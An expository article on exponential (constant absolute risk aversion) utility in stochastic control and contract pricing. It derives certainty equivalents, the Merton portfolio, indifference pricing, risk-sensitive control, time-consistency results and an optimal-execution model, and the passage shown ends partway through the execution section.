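# Exponential utility in stochastic control: when it reduces to mean-variance, and why it is used to price contracts

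## Risk aversion, certainty equivalents and hedging

Exponential utility models a decision-maker who dislikes risk, and who dislikes a given gamble equally whether rich or poor. Its formula is U(x) = -exp(-γx), where x is an amount of money and γ > 0 sets the strength of the dislike. Economists often call it CARA utility, for constant absolute risk aversion. They use it in models of investment and insurance, and it also appears in stochastic control, the mathematics of choosing actions over time when the future is random. In some cases it reduces a choice between gambles to a comparison of their averages and variances. Some mathematicians and traders also use it to price contracts, mostly ones whose risk they cannot pass on to the market.

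The idea of a utility function grew out of a puzzle that Nicolas Bernoulli posed in a letter of 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 unit if that takes one toss, 2 if it takes two, 4 if it takes three, and so on, doubling each time. Each possible length of game adds half a unit to the expected winnings, so the expectation is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of a prize rises more and more slowly as the prize grows. A player who owns 10 units and has logarithmic utility, for example, would pay at most 2.88 units for the game (Gollier, Hammitt and Treich, *Risk and Choice*, 2013). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its axioms in 1944. Laboratory experiments have since found many violations, but it remains the most widely used theory of choice under risk.

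In expected utility theory, a utility function assigns a score to each amount of money. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. If the function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to the score than the one before, the decision-maker is risk averse and prefers receiving the average of a gamble for sure to taking the gamble. If the function is a straight line, the decision-maker is risk neutral and considers only expected money.

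Suppose a coin flip pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and a person has exponential utility with γ = 0.01. The utility of heads is -exp(-1), or about -0.368, and the utility of tails is -exp(0) = -1. (It doesn't matter that these are negative, since adding a constant to every utility changes no decision.) The expected utility is the average of the two, -0.684. The certainty equivalent of the flip is the sure amount c that the person values exactly as much as the gamble. It solves -exp(-0.01c) = -0.684, which gives c = $37.99. The flip pays $50 on average, so the risk premium, which is what the person would give up on average to avoid the uncertainty, is $12.01.

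### Measuring risk aversion

The second derivative U'' describes how sharply the utility curve bends, so it looks like the natural measure of risk aversion. It fails because the scale of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all choices as they were and makes U'' ten times as large. John Pratt, in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964, reprinted 1992), removed the problem by dividing by the slope, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at the same measure independently in 1965. Absolute risk aversion at wealth x is

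A(x) = -U''(x) / U'(x).

The ratio has a direct meaning in money. Take a person with wealth w who faces a small gamble z with mean zero and variance σ². The risk premium p is the sure loss that hurts as much as the gamble, so U(w - p) = E[U(w + z)], where E stands for the expected value. For small risks the left side is close to U(w) - pU'(w). On the right, the term in z averages to zero and leaves U(w) + ½σ²U''(w). Setting the two equal gives

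p ≈ ½σ² A(w).

So the premium for a small risk is approximately half the variance times absolute risk aversion. In the coin flip, each outcome lies $50 from the mean, so the variance is 2,500 and the formula gives a premium of $12.50, compared with the exact $12.01. The approximation is decent even though this gamble is not very small.

Pratt also proved that if one person has higher absolute risk aversion than another at every level of wealth, the first demands at least as large a premium for every gamble, and that the converse holds too. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* includes a proof. Absolute risk aversion, a local measure of curvature, can therefore be used to compare people's aversion to large risks as well.

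Now suppose that A(x) is the same number γ at every wealth, so that -U''(x)/U'(x) = γ. The left side is minus the derivative of ln U'(x). Integrating once gives ln U'(x) = k - γx for some constant k, and hence U'(x) = exp(k) · exp(-γx). Integrating again gives

U(x) = -(exp(k)/γ) · exp(-γx) + C.

The positive factor in front and the added constant C do not affect any choice, so the utility function reduces to -exp(-γx). Exponential utility is therefore the only risk-averse utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, up to a positive scale and an added constant. If γ is zero, the same two integrations give a straight line, which is the risk-neutral case.

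The formula also shows why wealth does not affect the certainty equivalent. Giving the person an extra amount m multiplies every score by exp(-γm), the same factor for heads as for tails, so the ranking of gambles and their certainty equivalents do not change. The coin flip is worth $37.99 to this person whether they have $100 or $1,000 in the bank. To someone with logarithmic utility, it would be worth $41.42 with $100 in the bank and $48.81 with $1,000.

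Power utility, U(x) = x^b with b between 0 and 1, has absolute risk aversion (1 - b)/x, which falls as wealth grows, while its relative risk aversion (absolute risk aversion times wealth) stays at 1 - b. A person with power utility therefore judges a gamble over a given fraction of their wealth the same way at any level of wealth, while a person with exponential utility does so for a gamble over a given number of dollars.

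γ has units of one over money because U'' carries one more "per dollar" than U'. A γ of 0.01 per dollar becomes 0.0001 when money is measured in cents, so a value of γ is meaningless without its currency unit. The inverse, 1/γ, is an amount of money called risk tolerance, here $100. It is roughly the largest sum X for which the person would accept an even chance of winning X or losing half of X.

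Risk tolerance also shows which stakes count as large. With a tolerance of $100, a coin flip for $10 is worth $4.88, slightly less than its average of $5. A flip for $1,000 is worth $69.31, and no larger prize would make it worth more than $69.32. So a γ that looks sensible for one size of gamble can look absurd for another, and a bank's γ per dollar has to be many orders of magnitude smaller than a household's.

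### Decisions over time

The coin flip involves a single choice, but an investor who can trade every day makes a sequence of choices, each after seeing what has happened so far. This is a stochastic control problem. The state is whatever the investor needs to know to decide, which in the simplest case is the date and current wealth. The action is the choice itself, such as how many dollars to keep in a stock. The value function, V(t, x), is the highest expected utility the investor can achieve starting at time t with wealth x.

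The standard way to find V is to work backward from the final date T. No decision is left at T, so V(T, x) = U(x). One day earlier, for each level of wealth the investor might then have, the best action is the one with the highest expected value of V on the last day, which is a one-step choice like the coin flip. That gives V for the second-to-last day, and the procedure repeats back to the present. It works because the rest of a best plan must itself be a best plan from whatever date and wealth the investor has reached. This is Richard Bellman's optimality principle, also known as dynamic programming, and the survey *On some recent aspects of stochastic control and their applications* treats it as fundamental to control theory.

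In continuous time the one-day steps shrink to nothing, and the backward recursion becomes a differential equation. Let cash earn no interest, and let the stock's return over a short interval dt be μ dt + σ dW. Here μ is the average rate of return, σ is the volatility, and dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt. An investor who keeps a dollars in the stock then sees wealth change by

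dX = aμ dt + aσ dW.

Itô's formula, the chain rule for random processes, gives the average rate at which V changes while the investor holds a. As the open lecture notes *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) set out, it is the part of the change multiplied by dt. With subscripts for partial derivatives, it equals V_t + aμV_x + ½a²σ²V_xx. Now, V already assumes the best possible play from here on. A poor choice of a, even for a moment, makes V drift downward on average, and the best choice keeps the drift at exactly zero. Hence

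V_t + max over a of { aμV_x + ½a²σ²V_xx } = 0, with V(T, x) = U(x).

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation for this wealth process. More complicated problems add terms for other state variables, but the time derivative plus the best achievable drift still equals zero.

The expression in braces is a quadratic in a. When V is concave in wealth it peaks at

a = (μ/σ²) · (-V_x / V_xx).

The last factor is the inverse of the Pratt-Arrow measure, with the value function V in place of U. The investor's stock holding is therefore the reward per unit of variance times a risk tolerance that reflects everything the investor can still do before T. In general, this tolerance varies with wealth and time, and finding it requires solving the equation for V, which is usually the hard part.

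### Hedging and complete markets

The investor above holds the stock for its return, but someone who has sold a contract may hold the stock to cancel the contract's risk.

Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives*, prices a call option by finding a portfolio with the same payoff. A stock costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and the interest rate is zero. The option gives its owner the right to buy the stock tomorrow for $100, so it pays $10 if the stock rises and nothing if it falls. The portfolio is half a share, bought with $5 of one's own money and $45 of borrowed money. If the stock rises, the half share is worth $55, which leaves $10 after repaying the loan. If the stock falls, the half share is worth $45, which leaves nothing. The portfolio pays the same as the option, so the option must also cost $5. If it traded at $6, anyone could sell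 it, buy the portfolio for $5 and keep $1 without risk.

This argument doesn't use the probability that the stock rises or anyone's risk aversion. Cautious and reckless sellers arrive at the same $5 price because hedging removes all the risk.

Replication means building a portfolio that ends with exactly the contract's payoff, which over several periods requires trading along the way. Lorig extends the example to two days, with the stock rising or falling by 10% each day. The option then costs $5.25. The hedger starts with 0.525 of a share, then moves to 21/22 of a share if the stock rises on the first day or sells everything if it falls. The portfolio matches the option's payoff in every case.

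A market is complete if trading can replicate every payoff in this way, and incomplete otherwise. With only stock and cash to trade, a third possible stock price is enough to make the market incomplete. If the stock can go from $100 to $130, $100 or $70, the option to buy at $100 now pays $30, nothing or nothing. A portfolio of stock and cash has only two quantities to adjust to match these three outcomes. Half a share bought with $35 of borrowed money costs $15 and pays $30, $15 or nothing, which covers the seller in every outcome but pays $15 too much in the middle one. Lorig shows that any price strictly between $0 and $15 leaves no opportunity for a riskless profit. If a second option on the same stock had a market price, the seller could use it to match all three outcomes, and the first option would again have a single price.

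For some contracts no such instrument exists. If an insurer sells a policy that pays $1 million if a particular factory burns down within the year, it has nothing to buy that would offset the claim, because no stock or bond moves according to whether that building catches fire. Lorig sets a similar exercise about a contract on tomorrow's temperature, which nobody can trade either. The absence of riskless profits implies only that the premium lies above zero and below the present value of $1 million. Pooling the policy with thousands of others reduces the risk per policy, but it does not replicate the payoff, and it gives little help to a firm with one very large policy.

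For some contracts, trading removes only part of the risk and leaves the rest with the seller. Lorig writes that "there is no unique answer" to how to price contracts in such incomplete markets. One approach takes the expected payoff under adjusted probabilities inferred from market prices. Another finds the price at which a risk-averse agent is equally well off with and without the contract. The two approaches agree when trading can replicate the payoff exactly. Otherwise they can give different prices, and the seller still has to decide what to charge for the remaining risk.

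## What constant absolute risk aversion does to a dynamic problem

With exponential utility, as in the coin flip, an extra sure amount c only rescales every score:

U(x + c) = -exp(-γ(x + c)) = exp(-γc) · U(x).

When an investor makes many decisions in a row, this identity removes wealth from the entire problem, and most of the other special properties of exponential utility follow from it.

### Wealth factors out

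Let cash earn no interest for the moment. An investor with wealth x at time t ends with x + G, where G is the total gain from trading between t and the final date T. The investor already knows x at time t, so it comes out of the expectation:

V(t, x) = max E_t[-exp(-γ(x + G))] = -exp(-γx) · v_t, where v_t = min E_t[exp(-γG)].

E_t is the expected value given what the investor knows at time t, and the maximum and minimum are taken over trading strategies. The factor v_t depends on the date and market conditions but not on x. Grasselli and Hurd conclude from this, in *A Monte Carlo method for exponential hedging of contingent claims*, that the best strategy does not depend on wealth either. The certainty equivalent of having wealth x and being free to trade is x - (1/γ) ln v_t.

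Suppose a stock rises 10% in a day with probability 0.6 and falls 10% with probability 0.4, and the investor has γ = 0.01 per dollar. On the last day, an investor who holds a dollars of stock gains or loses 0.1a, and so wants to minimise

0.6 exp(-0.001a) + 0.4 exp(0.001a).

The minimum is 0.9798, at a = $202.73. The last day contributes this same factor whatever happens the day before, so it doesn't affect the earlier decision. The investor again holds $202.73, and the factor for the two days is 0.9798², or 0.96. Two days of access to this stock are therefore worth -100 ln 0.96 = $4.08, whether the investor has $100 or $1 million. An investor with logarithmic utility and $100 would hold $200 of the same stock on the first day, then $240 after a rise or $160 after a fall.

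The saving in computation can be large. Suppose a computer tabulates the value function for 100 levels of wealth, 100 stock prices and 100 levels of volatility. That makes a million combinations for each date, and without wealth there are only 10,000. Grasselli and Hurd use this to learn trading strategies from simulated price histories, working backward from T. At each date their program looks for the holding h, a function of market conditions Z, that achieves the minimum in

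v_k(Z) = min over h of E[exp(-γ h ΔS) · v_{k+1}(Z') | Z],

where ΔS is the next change in the stock price and Z' is the next state of the market. They had no workable version for other utility functions. There the best trade depends on current wealth, wealth depends on earlier trades, and a backward calculation has not yet reached those.

Grasselli and Hurd tested the method on a one-year put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a stock at a fixed price. The stock price started at 1 and trading took place weekly. With 100,000 simulated histories, the program priced the option at 0.0792, against an exact value of 0.0797. The trading strategies it learned were much less accurate than the prices, and Grasselli and Hurd did not consider them reliable.

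The factorisation holds only if the set of possible trading gains is the same at every level of wealth. A borrowing limit that depends on wealth breaks this condition, as does a requirement that wealth stay positive.

### The Merton problem

In 1969 Robert Merton asked how an investor should divide money between a stock and a safe asset over time. For exponential utility the answer has a simple formula, and Arzel and Lehdili (2026), in *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging*, derive it by substitution. Now let cash earn interest at rate r. An investor with a dollars in the stock has wealth that changes by

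dX = (rX + a(μ - r)) dt + aσ dW,

and the HJB equation becomes

V_t + rxV_x + max over a of { a(μ - r)V_x + ½a²σ²V_xx } = 0, with V(T, x) = -exp(-γx).

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar at T, so the coefficient on wealth should vary with time. This suggests trying

V(t, x) = -exp(-γφ(t)x + ψ(t)),

with φ(T) = 1 and ψ(T) = 0. The derivatives are V_x = -γφV and V_xx = γ²φ²V. The best holding is then a = (μ - r)/(γσ²φ), and at this holding the expression in braces equals -V(μ - r)²/(2σ²). Dividing the whole equation by V leaves

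-γx(φ' + rφ) + ψ' - (μ - r)²/(2σ²) = 0.

This must hold for every x, so φ' = -rφ and ψ' = (μ - r)²/(2σ²). The solutions are φ = exp(r(T - t)) and ψ = -(μ - r)²(T - t)/(2σ²). The guess works, and the number of dollars to hold in the stock is

a*(t) = (μ - r) · exp(-r(T - t)) / (γσ²).

The optimal dollar holding of stock does not depend on wealth. If the stock returns 5 percentage points more than cash on average, with 20% volatility, and the interest rate is 3%, an investor with γ = 0.01 holds $125 of stock just before T and $92.60 ten years earlier. The holding is smaller early on because gains made then have longer to earn interest, so a dollar of risk taken early becomes more than a dollar of risk at T. Ten years of access to the stock add $31.25 to the certainty equivalent, measured in dollars at T, for every investor with this γ, whatever their wealth. Real households tend to put more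 dollars into stocks as they get richer, and this mismatch is a standard criticism of exponential utility.

Keeping a set number of dollars in the stock means selling shares after the price rises and buying after it falls. Arzel and Lehdili also consider an investor who has sold a call option. In their model, trading the stock replicates the option, and the investor holds the replicating number of shares plus exactly the position above. Selling the option changes the investor's wealth along the way, but wealth does not affect how much stock the investor wants for its return, so the two positions add up.

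### Where the quadratic term comes from

In the Merton problem, the stock's average return and volatility are constant. If they vary with a random quantity, or if the investor expects a payoff that depends on one, the factor v becomes a function of that quantity. The logarithm of v then satisfies an equation with an extra term.

Take someone who does not trade at all and will receive h(Y) at time T. The quantity Y moves according to dY = g dt + β dW, where g is its average rate of change and β is the size of its shocks. Let v(t, y) = E[exp(-γh(Y_T))], given that Y = y at time t. This is a running forecast of one final number, so it has no drift, and Itô's formula gives

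v_t + gv_y + ½β²v_yy = 0.

The certainty equivalent is C = -(1/γ) ln v, so v = exp(-γC). Differentiating once gives v_y = -γC_y v. Differentiating again gives v_yy = (γ²C_y² - γC_yy)v, where the square comes from applying the chain rule to the exponential twice. Substituting and dividing by -γv produces

C_t + gC_y + ½β²C_yy - (γ/2)β²C_y² = 0.

Apart from the last term, the left side is the average rate at which C changes. The product βC_y is the size of the random shocks to C, so β²C_y² is the variance of C per unit of time. C therefore rises on average at γ/2 times this variance, which is Pratt's risk premium applied at every instant. The error in Pratt's approximation disappears because the gamble over each instant is infinitely small.

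Trading can remove some of this charge. Hernández-Hernández, in *On the relation between risk sensitive control and indifference pricing*, lets the stock's average return μ and volatility σ depend on Y, with a correlation of ρ between the shocks to Y and the shocks to the stock. Interest is zero. Writing the value function as -exp(-γ(x + C(t, y))) and solving for the best holding gives

a = μ/(γσ²) - (ρβ/σ)C_y

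C_t + (g - ρμβ/σ)C_y + ½β²C_yy - (γ/2)(1 - ρ²)β²C_y² + μ²/(2γσ²) = 0.

The holding has a Merton part and a part that offsets changes in Y. The stock can offset only the shocks it shares with Y, so the quadratic term is multiplied by 1 - ρ², the share of Y's variance that the stock can't offset. If the correlation is 1 or -1, the quadratic term vanishes and the equation becomes linear. The market is then complete, and the value of a contract written on Y doesn't depend on γ. If the correlation is zero, the stock can't offset any changes in Y, and the quadratic term isn't reduced.

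### Risk-sensitive control

Hernández-Hernández also shows that, once wealth has dropped out, what is left is a problem that control engineers already knew. A change of probabilities absorbs the random part of the trading gains, and the investor then maximises

-(1/γ) ln E^Q[exp(-γ ∫ (aμ - ½γa²σ²) du)].

Under the new probabilities Q, the average rate of change of Y falls by γρaσβ, so the stock holding affects how Y evolves as well as earning a return. Problems whose objective is the exponential of a running total belong to risk-sensitive control. Engineers usually write them in terms of costs and minimise (1/γ) ln E[exp(γ × total cost)] instead of the expected cost.

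Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied the criterion in 1972 for Markov decision processes, in which a system moves at random between states with probabilities that depend on the action. Ordinary dynamic programming adds today's cost to the expected future cost, but with the exponential, each step multiplies. Under a fixed rule of action, the expectation eventually grows or shrinks by a constant ratio per step. This ratio is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities, each weighted by the exponential of its cost, and its logarithm divided by γ is the long-run cost per step. In the example with the 10% stock moves, the ratio is 0.9798 a day, which is worth $2.04 a day to the investor.

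In 1973 David Jacobson solved the case that engineers use most, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. A one-step version is enough to show how it behaves. A machine is a distance x from its target. The controller applies a correction u, noise w with mean zero and variance s² then hits the machine, and the cost is u² + (x + u + w)². A risk-neutral controller chooses u = -x/2 however strong the noise is. For the exponential criterion, a standard integral gives

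(1/γ) ln E[exp(γ(x + u + w)²)] = (x + u)²/(1 - 2γs²) - ln(1 - 2γs²)/(2γ),

provided that 2γs² is less than 1. The best correction is then

u = -x/(2 - 2γs²).

With s² = 1 and γ = 0.25, the controller corrects two thirds of the error instead of half. As γ approaches 0.5, the correction approaches the full error. When γ is 0.5 or more, the expectation is infinite for every u, so the criterion no longer ranks the actions. Peter Whittle, who developed the theory further, called this neurotic breakdown. It happens because the probability of a large shock w falls like exp(-w²/(2s²)) while its penalty grows like exp(γw²), and at these values of γ the penalty grows at least as fast as the probability falls. The Merton problem does not break down for any γ, because wealth there is linear in the shock, not quadratic.

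### Caution about the model

The certainty equivalent has a second formula with no utility function in it. For a payoff X and a set of probabilities P,

-(1/γ) ln E_P[exp(-γX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/γ) H(Q|P) }.

Q ranges over alternative probabilities. The relative entropy H(Q|P) is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probabilities to P's. It is zero when Q and P agree and grows as they become more different.

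To see why the formula holds, let Q* be the probabilities obtained by multiplying the probability of each outcome by exp(-γX) and rescaling so that they sum to one. Writing C for the certainty equivalent and substituting the definitions gives, for any Q,

E_Q[X] + (1/γ) H(Q|P) = C + (1/γ) H(Q|Q*).

The last term is never negative and equals zero only at Q = Q*, so the minimum is C.

For the coin flip that pays $100 on heads, with γ = 0.01, the probability of heads under Q* is 26.9% instead of 50%. The expected payoff under these odds is $26.89, and the entropy term adds $11.09. Their unrounded sum is $37.99, the same certainty equivalent as before.

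So a person with exponential utility behaves like someone who does not fully trust the stated probabilities. They consider how bad things would be under other probabilities, but give less weight to those further from P. γ measures this distrust. When γ is small, the penalty for departing from P is large and the result is close to the ordinary expected payoff. When γ is very large, the penalty almost vanishes and the result approaches the worst possible outcome. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) places this in a wider family of criteria that take the worst expected loss over many models, each with its own penalty, and describes robustness to model uncertainty as one of the family's most appealing properties. For exponential utility, the penalty is relative entropy divided by γ.

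The two readings give the same number for every gamble, so we cannot tell from a person's choices which one is true of them. The pessimistic belief also depends on the gamble, since the adjusted odds would move against tails if the same coin paid on tails. Someone who knows that the coin is fair and still applies γ = 0.01 behaves as the formula describes, which is hard to explain as distrust of the odds.

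The formula also explains the breakdown in the control example. There the alternative probabilities can shift the average noise by d, at a penalty of d²/(2γs²), and the controller in effect plays against an opponent who picks d to maximise

(x + u + d)² - d²/(2γs²).

Jacobson related the control problem to a deterministic game of this kind. When 2γs² reaches 1, the opponent's gain from a larger d exceeds the penalty, so the cost has no upper limit.

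### Time consistency

Let C_t(X) = -(1/γ) ln E_t[exp(-γX)] be the certainty equivalent of a payoff X, judged at time t. Suppose that at an earlier time s, the person replaces the payoff by the value that they will put on it at t. Then

C_s(C_t(X)) = -(1/γ) ln E_s[exp(-γC_t(X))] = -(1/γ) ln E_s[E_t[exp(-γX)]] = C_s(X).

The second step holds because exp(-γC_t(X)) is E_t[exp(-γX)]. The last step is the law of iterated expectations, which says that today's average of tomorrow's averages is today's average. So if a person will prefer one payoff to another at t whatever happens in the meantime, they already prefer it at s. Variance lacks this property, because today's variance also includes the variance of tomorrow's expected values.

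The proof needs γ to be the same at both dates. Suppose someone has γ = 0.01 today and will have γ = 0.02 tomorrow, and the coin flip for $100 takes place the day after tomorrow. Today the flip is worth $37.99 to this person, so they would turn down a sure $30 for it. Tomorrow, without having learned anything new, they will value it at $28.31 and take the $30. Acciaio and Penner prove that a constant γ is sufficient for time consistency, and also necessary if enough new information keeps arriving.

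A plan can be time consistent for one final date and still differ from the plan for another. This matters to an investor who plans for ten years but might stop after one. Berton, De Donno and Maggis (2025), in *On consistency of optimal portfolio choice for state-dependent exponential utilities*, study this in a complete market, using discounted wealth. With a constant γ, the ten-year and one-year plans match over the first year only if the square of (μ - r)/σ follows a path known in advance. If it moves at random, the investor also holds stock to hedge against changes in future opportunities, and the size of that position depends on how many years remain. Someone who follows the one-year plan may then end the year with too little money to continue on the ten-year plan. Power utility has the same problem, but logarithmic utility does not. Berton and colleagues show that the plans can match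 under exponential utility if γ varies with the market in a particular way.

### Which other criteria are time consistent

Every expected utility maximiser with an unchanging utility function is time consistent, by the same argument from iterated expectations. What singles out exponential utility is the combination of time consistency with other requirements. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider rules that give each random payoff a value in money at every date, where a payoff that is at least as good in every outcome never gets a lower value. They then impose four conditions:

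- Adding a sure amount m to a payoff raises its value by m.
- Any chance of a loss, with no chance of a gain, lowers the value below zero.
- The rule is time consistent.
- Today's value depends only on the probability distribution of the final payoff.

They prove that only the exponential certainty equivalents satisfy all of this. The family includes the expected payoff (the limit as γ goes to zero) and the worst possible outcome (the limit as γ goes to infinity). It also includes negative γ, which describes someone who likes risk, unless we require that diversification never lowers the value.

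Kupper and Schachermayer also show that without the condition about sure amounts, and with some continuity conditions, the remaining rules are the certainty equivalents of all increasing, continuous utility functions, including logarithmic and power utility. So time consistency and dependence on the final distribution lead to expected utility, and the condition about sure amounts narrows expected utility to the exponential and linear cases. People who think wealth should affect attitudes to risk will reject that condition, and then the theorem gives them no reason to use exponential utility.

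The original proof approximates an arbitrary payoff by a random walk stopped at a suitable time, which needs infinitely many periods. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove the result with only two. Suppose tomorrow's gamble is independent of today's news. They first show that the gamble's value cannot depend on the news, because otherwise two payoffs with the same distribution would get different values. Next, let the news decide which of several such gambles a person will face. By time consistency, replacing each gamble by its certainty equivalent leaves the value of the whole unchanged. A theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti then implies that, leaving aside the worst-case rule, the value must be u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for some increasing function u, which is the certainty equivalent under expected utility.

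The condition about sure amounts finishes the proof. It forces shifting every payoff by m to act on u as a rescaling, so that

u(x + m) = A(m)u(x) + B(m).

Shifting by m and then by n is the same as shifting by m + n, so A(m + n) = A(m)A(n), and therefore A(m) = exp(-γm) for some γ. If γ is zero, u is a straight line. Otherwise, adding a suitable constant to u turns the equation into u(x + m) = exp(-γm)u(x), the identity that removed wealth from the investor's problem.

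Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in continuous time in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*. They use backward stochastic differential equations, which compute a payoff's value by working backward from T and subtracting a charge for risk at each instant. The charge can depend on the current value and on z, the size of the shocks to that value. If a payoff with no risk carries no charge, the value depends only on the payoff's distribution exactly when the charge is k|z|², where k may vary only with the current value. If adding a sure amount must also raise the value by that amount, k is constant. The charge is then the quadratic term in the equation for C, with k = γ/2.

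### When the timing of news may count

Beiglböck and colleagues question the requirement that only the final distribution matters. Two contracts may each pay $1 with the same probability, but one is decided tomorrow and the other in a year. Their final distributions are the same, so Kupper and Schachermayer's condition gives them the same value today, even though the first contract's owner will learn the outcome sooner. Beiglböck and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one that lets the value depend on both the final distribution and how information about the payoff arrives.

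Many more rules satisfy the weaker condition. We can take almost any one-period rule that depends only on the distribution, apply it to the last period, then to the resulting values one period earlier, and so on back to today. The rule can differ from date to date. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity condition, this procedure gives exactly the time-consistent rules of this kind.

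One such one-period rule is average value at risk, the average loss over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes, which banks call expected shortfall. Suppose a firm loses $100 if two fair coins both land tails, and it applies the rule to the worst half of outcomes. If both coins land on the same day, the loss has probability 1/4, and the average over the worst half is $50. Now suppose one coin lands today and the other tomorrow. If today's coin lands tails, the loss has probability 1/2, and the rule gives $100. If it lands heads, the rule gives zero. Applying the rule today to these two equally likely values gives $100. The final distribution is the same, but the assessed loss doubles when the firm learns the outcome in two steps. With exponential utility and γ = 0.01, the firm assesses the loss at $35.74 in both cases.

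The case for singling out exponential utility therefore depends partly on whether the arrival of news should matter in itself. A bank that must meet capital requirements every day has much more reason to care about news that arrives before the payoff than someone who will look only at the final sum.

These theorems also leave out trading. An investor who can trade may value two payoffs with the same distribution differently, even with exponential utility. Suppose the stock that rises or falls 10% in a day starts at $100, and a lottery ticket independent of the stock pays $10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. An option to buy the stock tomorrow at $100 has the same payoff distribution as the ticket. The investor with γ = 0.01 values the ticket at $5.88 but the option at only $5, the cost of the portfolio that replicates it.

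## When exponential utility reduces to mean-variance

The mean-variance criterion scores a payoff by its expected value minus γ/2 times its variance. For a small gamble, exponential utility gives nearly the same score, by Pratt's approximation. If the payoff is normally distributed, the two scores are equal for a gamble of any size.

### Normally distributed payoffs

Let X be a normal payoff with mean m and variance s². Write it as X = m + sW, where W is a standard normal variable, with mean zero and variance one. Then E[exp(-γX)] = exp(-γm) · E[exp(-γsW)], and the last factor is the integral of exp(-γsw) against the bell curve:

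E[exp(-γsW)] = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(-γsw - w²/2) dw.

Completing the square turns the exponent into -(w + γs)²/2 + γ²s²/2. The first term gives a bell curve centred on -γs, which integrates to one like any other bell curve. What remains is exp(γ²s²/2). (Statisticians call E[exp(θX)], as a function of θ, the moment generating function of X. This is its value at θ = -γ.) The certainty equivalent is therefore

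-(1/γ) ln E[exp(-γX)] = m - γs²/2.

The $100 coin flip has a mean and standard deviation of $50. To someone with γ = 0.01, the flip is worth $37.99, and a normally distributed payoff with the same mean and standard deviation is worth $37.50. A normal payoff with the same mean but a standard deviation of $500 is worth minus $1,200, and the mean-variance formula is still exact.

For a normal payoff, the shifted bell curve is the payoff's distribution under the pessimistic probabilities Q* in the entropy formula. It is again normal, with the same variance and a mean of m - γs², so caution about the model amounts to caution about the average payoff. In the example, Q* lowers the expected payoff from $50 to $25, and the entropy term adds back $12.50.

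Any expected utility maximiser ranks normal payoffs by mean and variance, because those two numbers determine the distribution. With most utility functions, the extra mean needed to offset one more unit of variance depends on the current mean and variance. With exponential utility it is always γ/2. An investor who can put a dollar amount a into an asset with mean excess return μ and variance σ² therefore maximises aμ - γa²σ²/2, which gives a = μ/(γσ²), the Merton holding. Suppose an investor who already owns a payoff Z adds a payoff X with mean m and variance s², where X and Z are jointly normal. The gain is m - γs²/2 - γ·cov(X, Z), so X is worth more if it tends to pay when Z does not.

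### Normal wealth over time

A trader's payoff is final wealth, and its distribution depends on the trading strategy. Exponential utility therefore reduces to mean-variance only if final wealth is normal under every strategy being compared.

Take a trader who holds q_t shares at time t, with no interest on cash. Suppose the share price follows arithmetic Brownian motion, dS = μ dt + σ dW, where μ and σ are now amounts of dollars per share. Final wealth is

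x + μ∫q dt + σ∫q dW.

If the trader fixes the whole path of q at the start, the last integral is a sum of independent normal shocks with known weights. It is normal with variance ∫q² dt, so the plan has a certainty equivalent of exactly

x + μ∫q dt - (γσ²/2)∫q² dt.

Under geometric Brownian motion, the more common model of stock prices, the size of a shock is proportional to the price, so holding a fixed number of shares gives lognormal final wealth. Holding a fixed dollar amount of the stock still gives normal wealth, because each dollar earns μ dt + σ dW whatever the price. The Merton investor's wealth is also normal, because the best dollar holding follows a path set in advance. Holding $125 for ten years at 5 percentage points over cash earns $62.50 on average, with a variance of 6,250. The mean-variance score is 62.50 - 0.005 × 6,250 = $31.25, the same figure the HJB equation gave.

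The payoff must also be linear in the shocks. A forward contract, which commits its owner to buy a share later at a price agreed now, meets this condition when the share price is normally distributed. A call option does not, because its payoff cannot fall below zero.

A strategy that reacts to prices can break the condition even when prices are arithmetic. Suppose a share price moves like a standard Brownian motion W over one day, with no drift, and a trader always holds 2bW_t shares. If b is positive, this trader buys after rises and sells after falls. By Itô's formula, d(W²) = 2W dW + dt, so the day's gain is

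∫2bW dW = b(W₁² - 1),

where W₁ is the price change over the full day. This gain is the square of a normal variable, rescaled and shifted, and its distribution is very lopsided. With b > 0 the trader can lose at most b and has no limit on gains. With b < 0 the trader can gain at most |b| and has no limit on losses.

The mean-variance criterion can replace exponential utility in a dynamic problem if the best strategy doesn't depend on price moves, as is the case in one problem that matters to trading firms.

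### Selling a large block of shares

If a fund has to sell 200,000 shares by the end of the day, selling fast uses up the available buyers and gets worse prices, while selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to price moves on the shares it still holds. Around 2000, Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss proposed a simple model of this problem in which the seller trades off expected cost against variance, and brokers have used versions of it since. *Optimal execution and block trade pricing* (Guéant, 2012) studies a seller with exponential utility in a more general version of the model.

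The seller holds q_t shares, sells v_t shares per day, and must reach zero at time T. The price follows dS = σ dW. Selling costs V·L(v/V) per unit of time, where V is the market's trading volume and L is a convex function, so each share costs more to sell when the seller makes up a larger part of the volume. Guéant also lets sales push the price down permanently, but the total loss from that effect is the same for every schedule, so I leave it out here. Integrating the sales revenue by parts gives the final cash:

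X = q₀S₀ - ∫V·L(v/V) dt + σ∫q dW.

The first term is the market value of the shares at the start, and the second is the cost of execution. The third is the gain or loss from price moves on shares not yet sold.

For a schedule fixed in advance X is normal, and its certainty equivalent is q₀S₀ - I(q), with

I(q) = ∫[V·L(v/V) + ½γσ²q²] dt.

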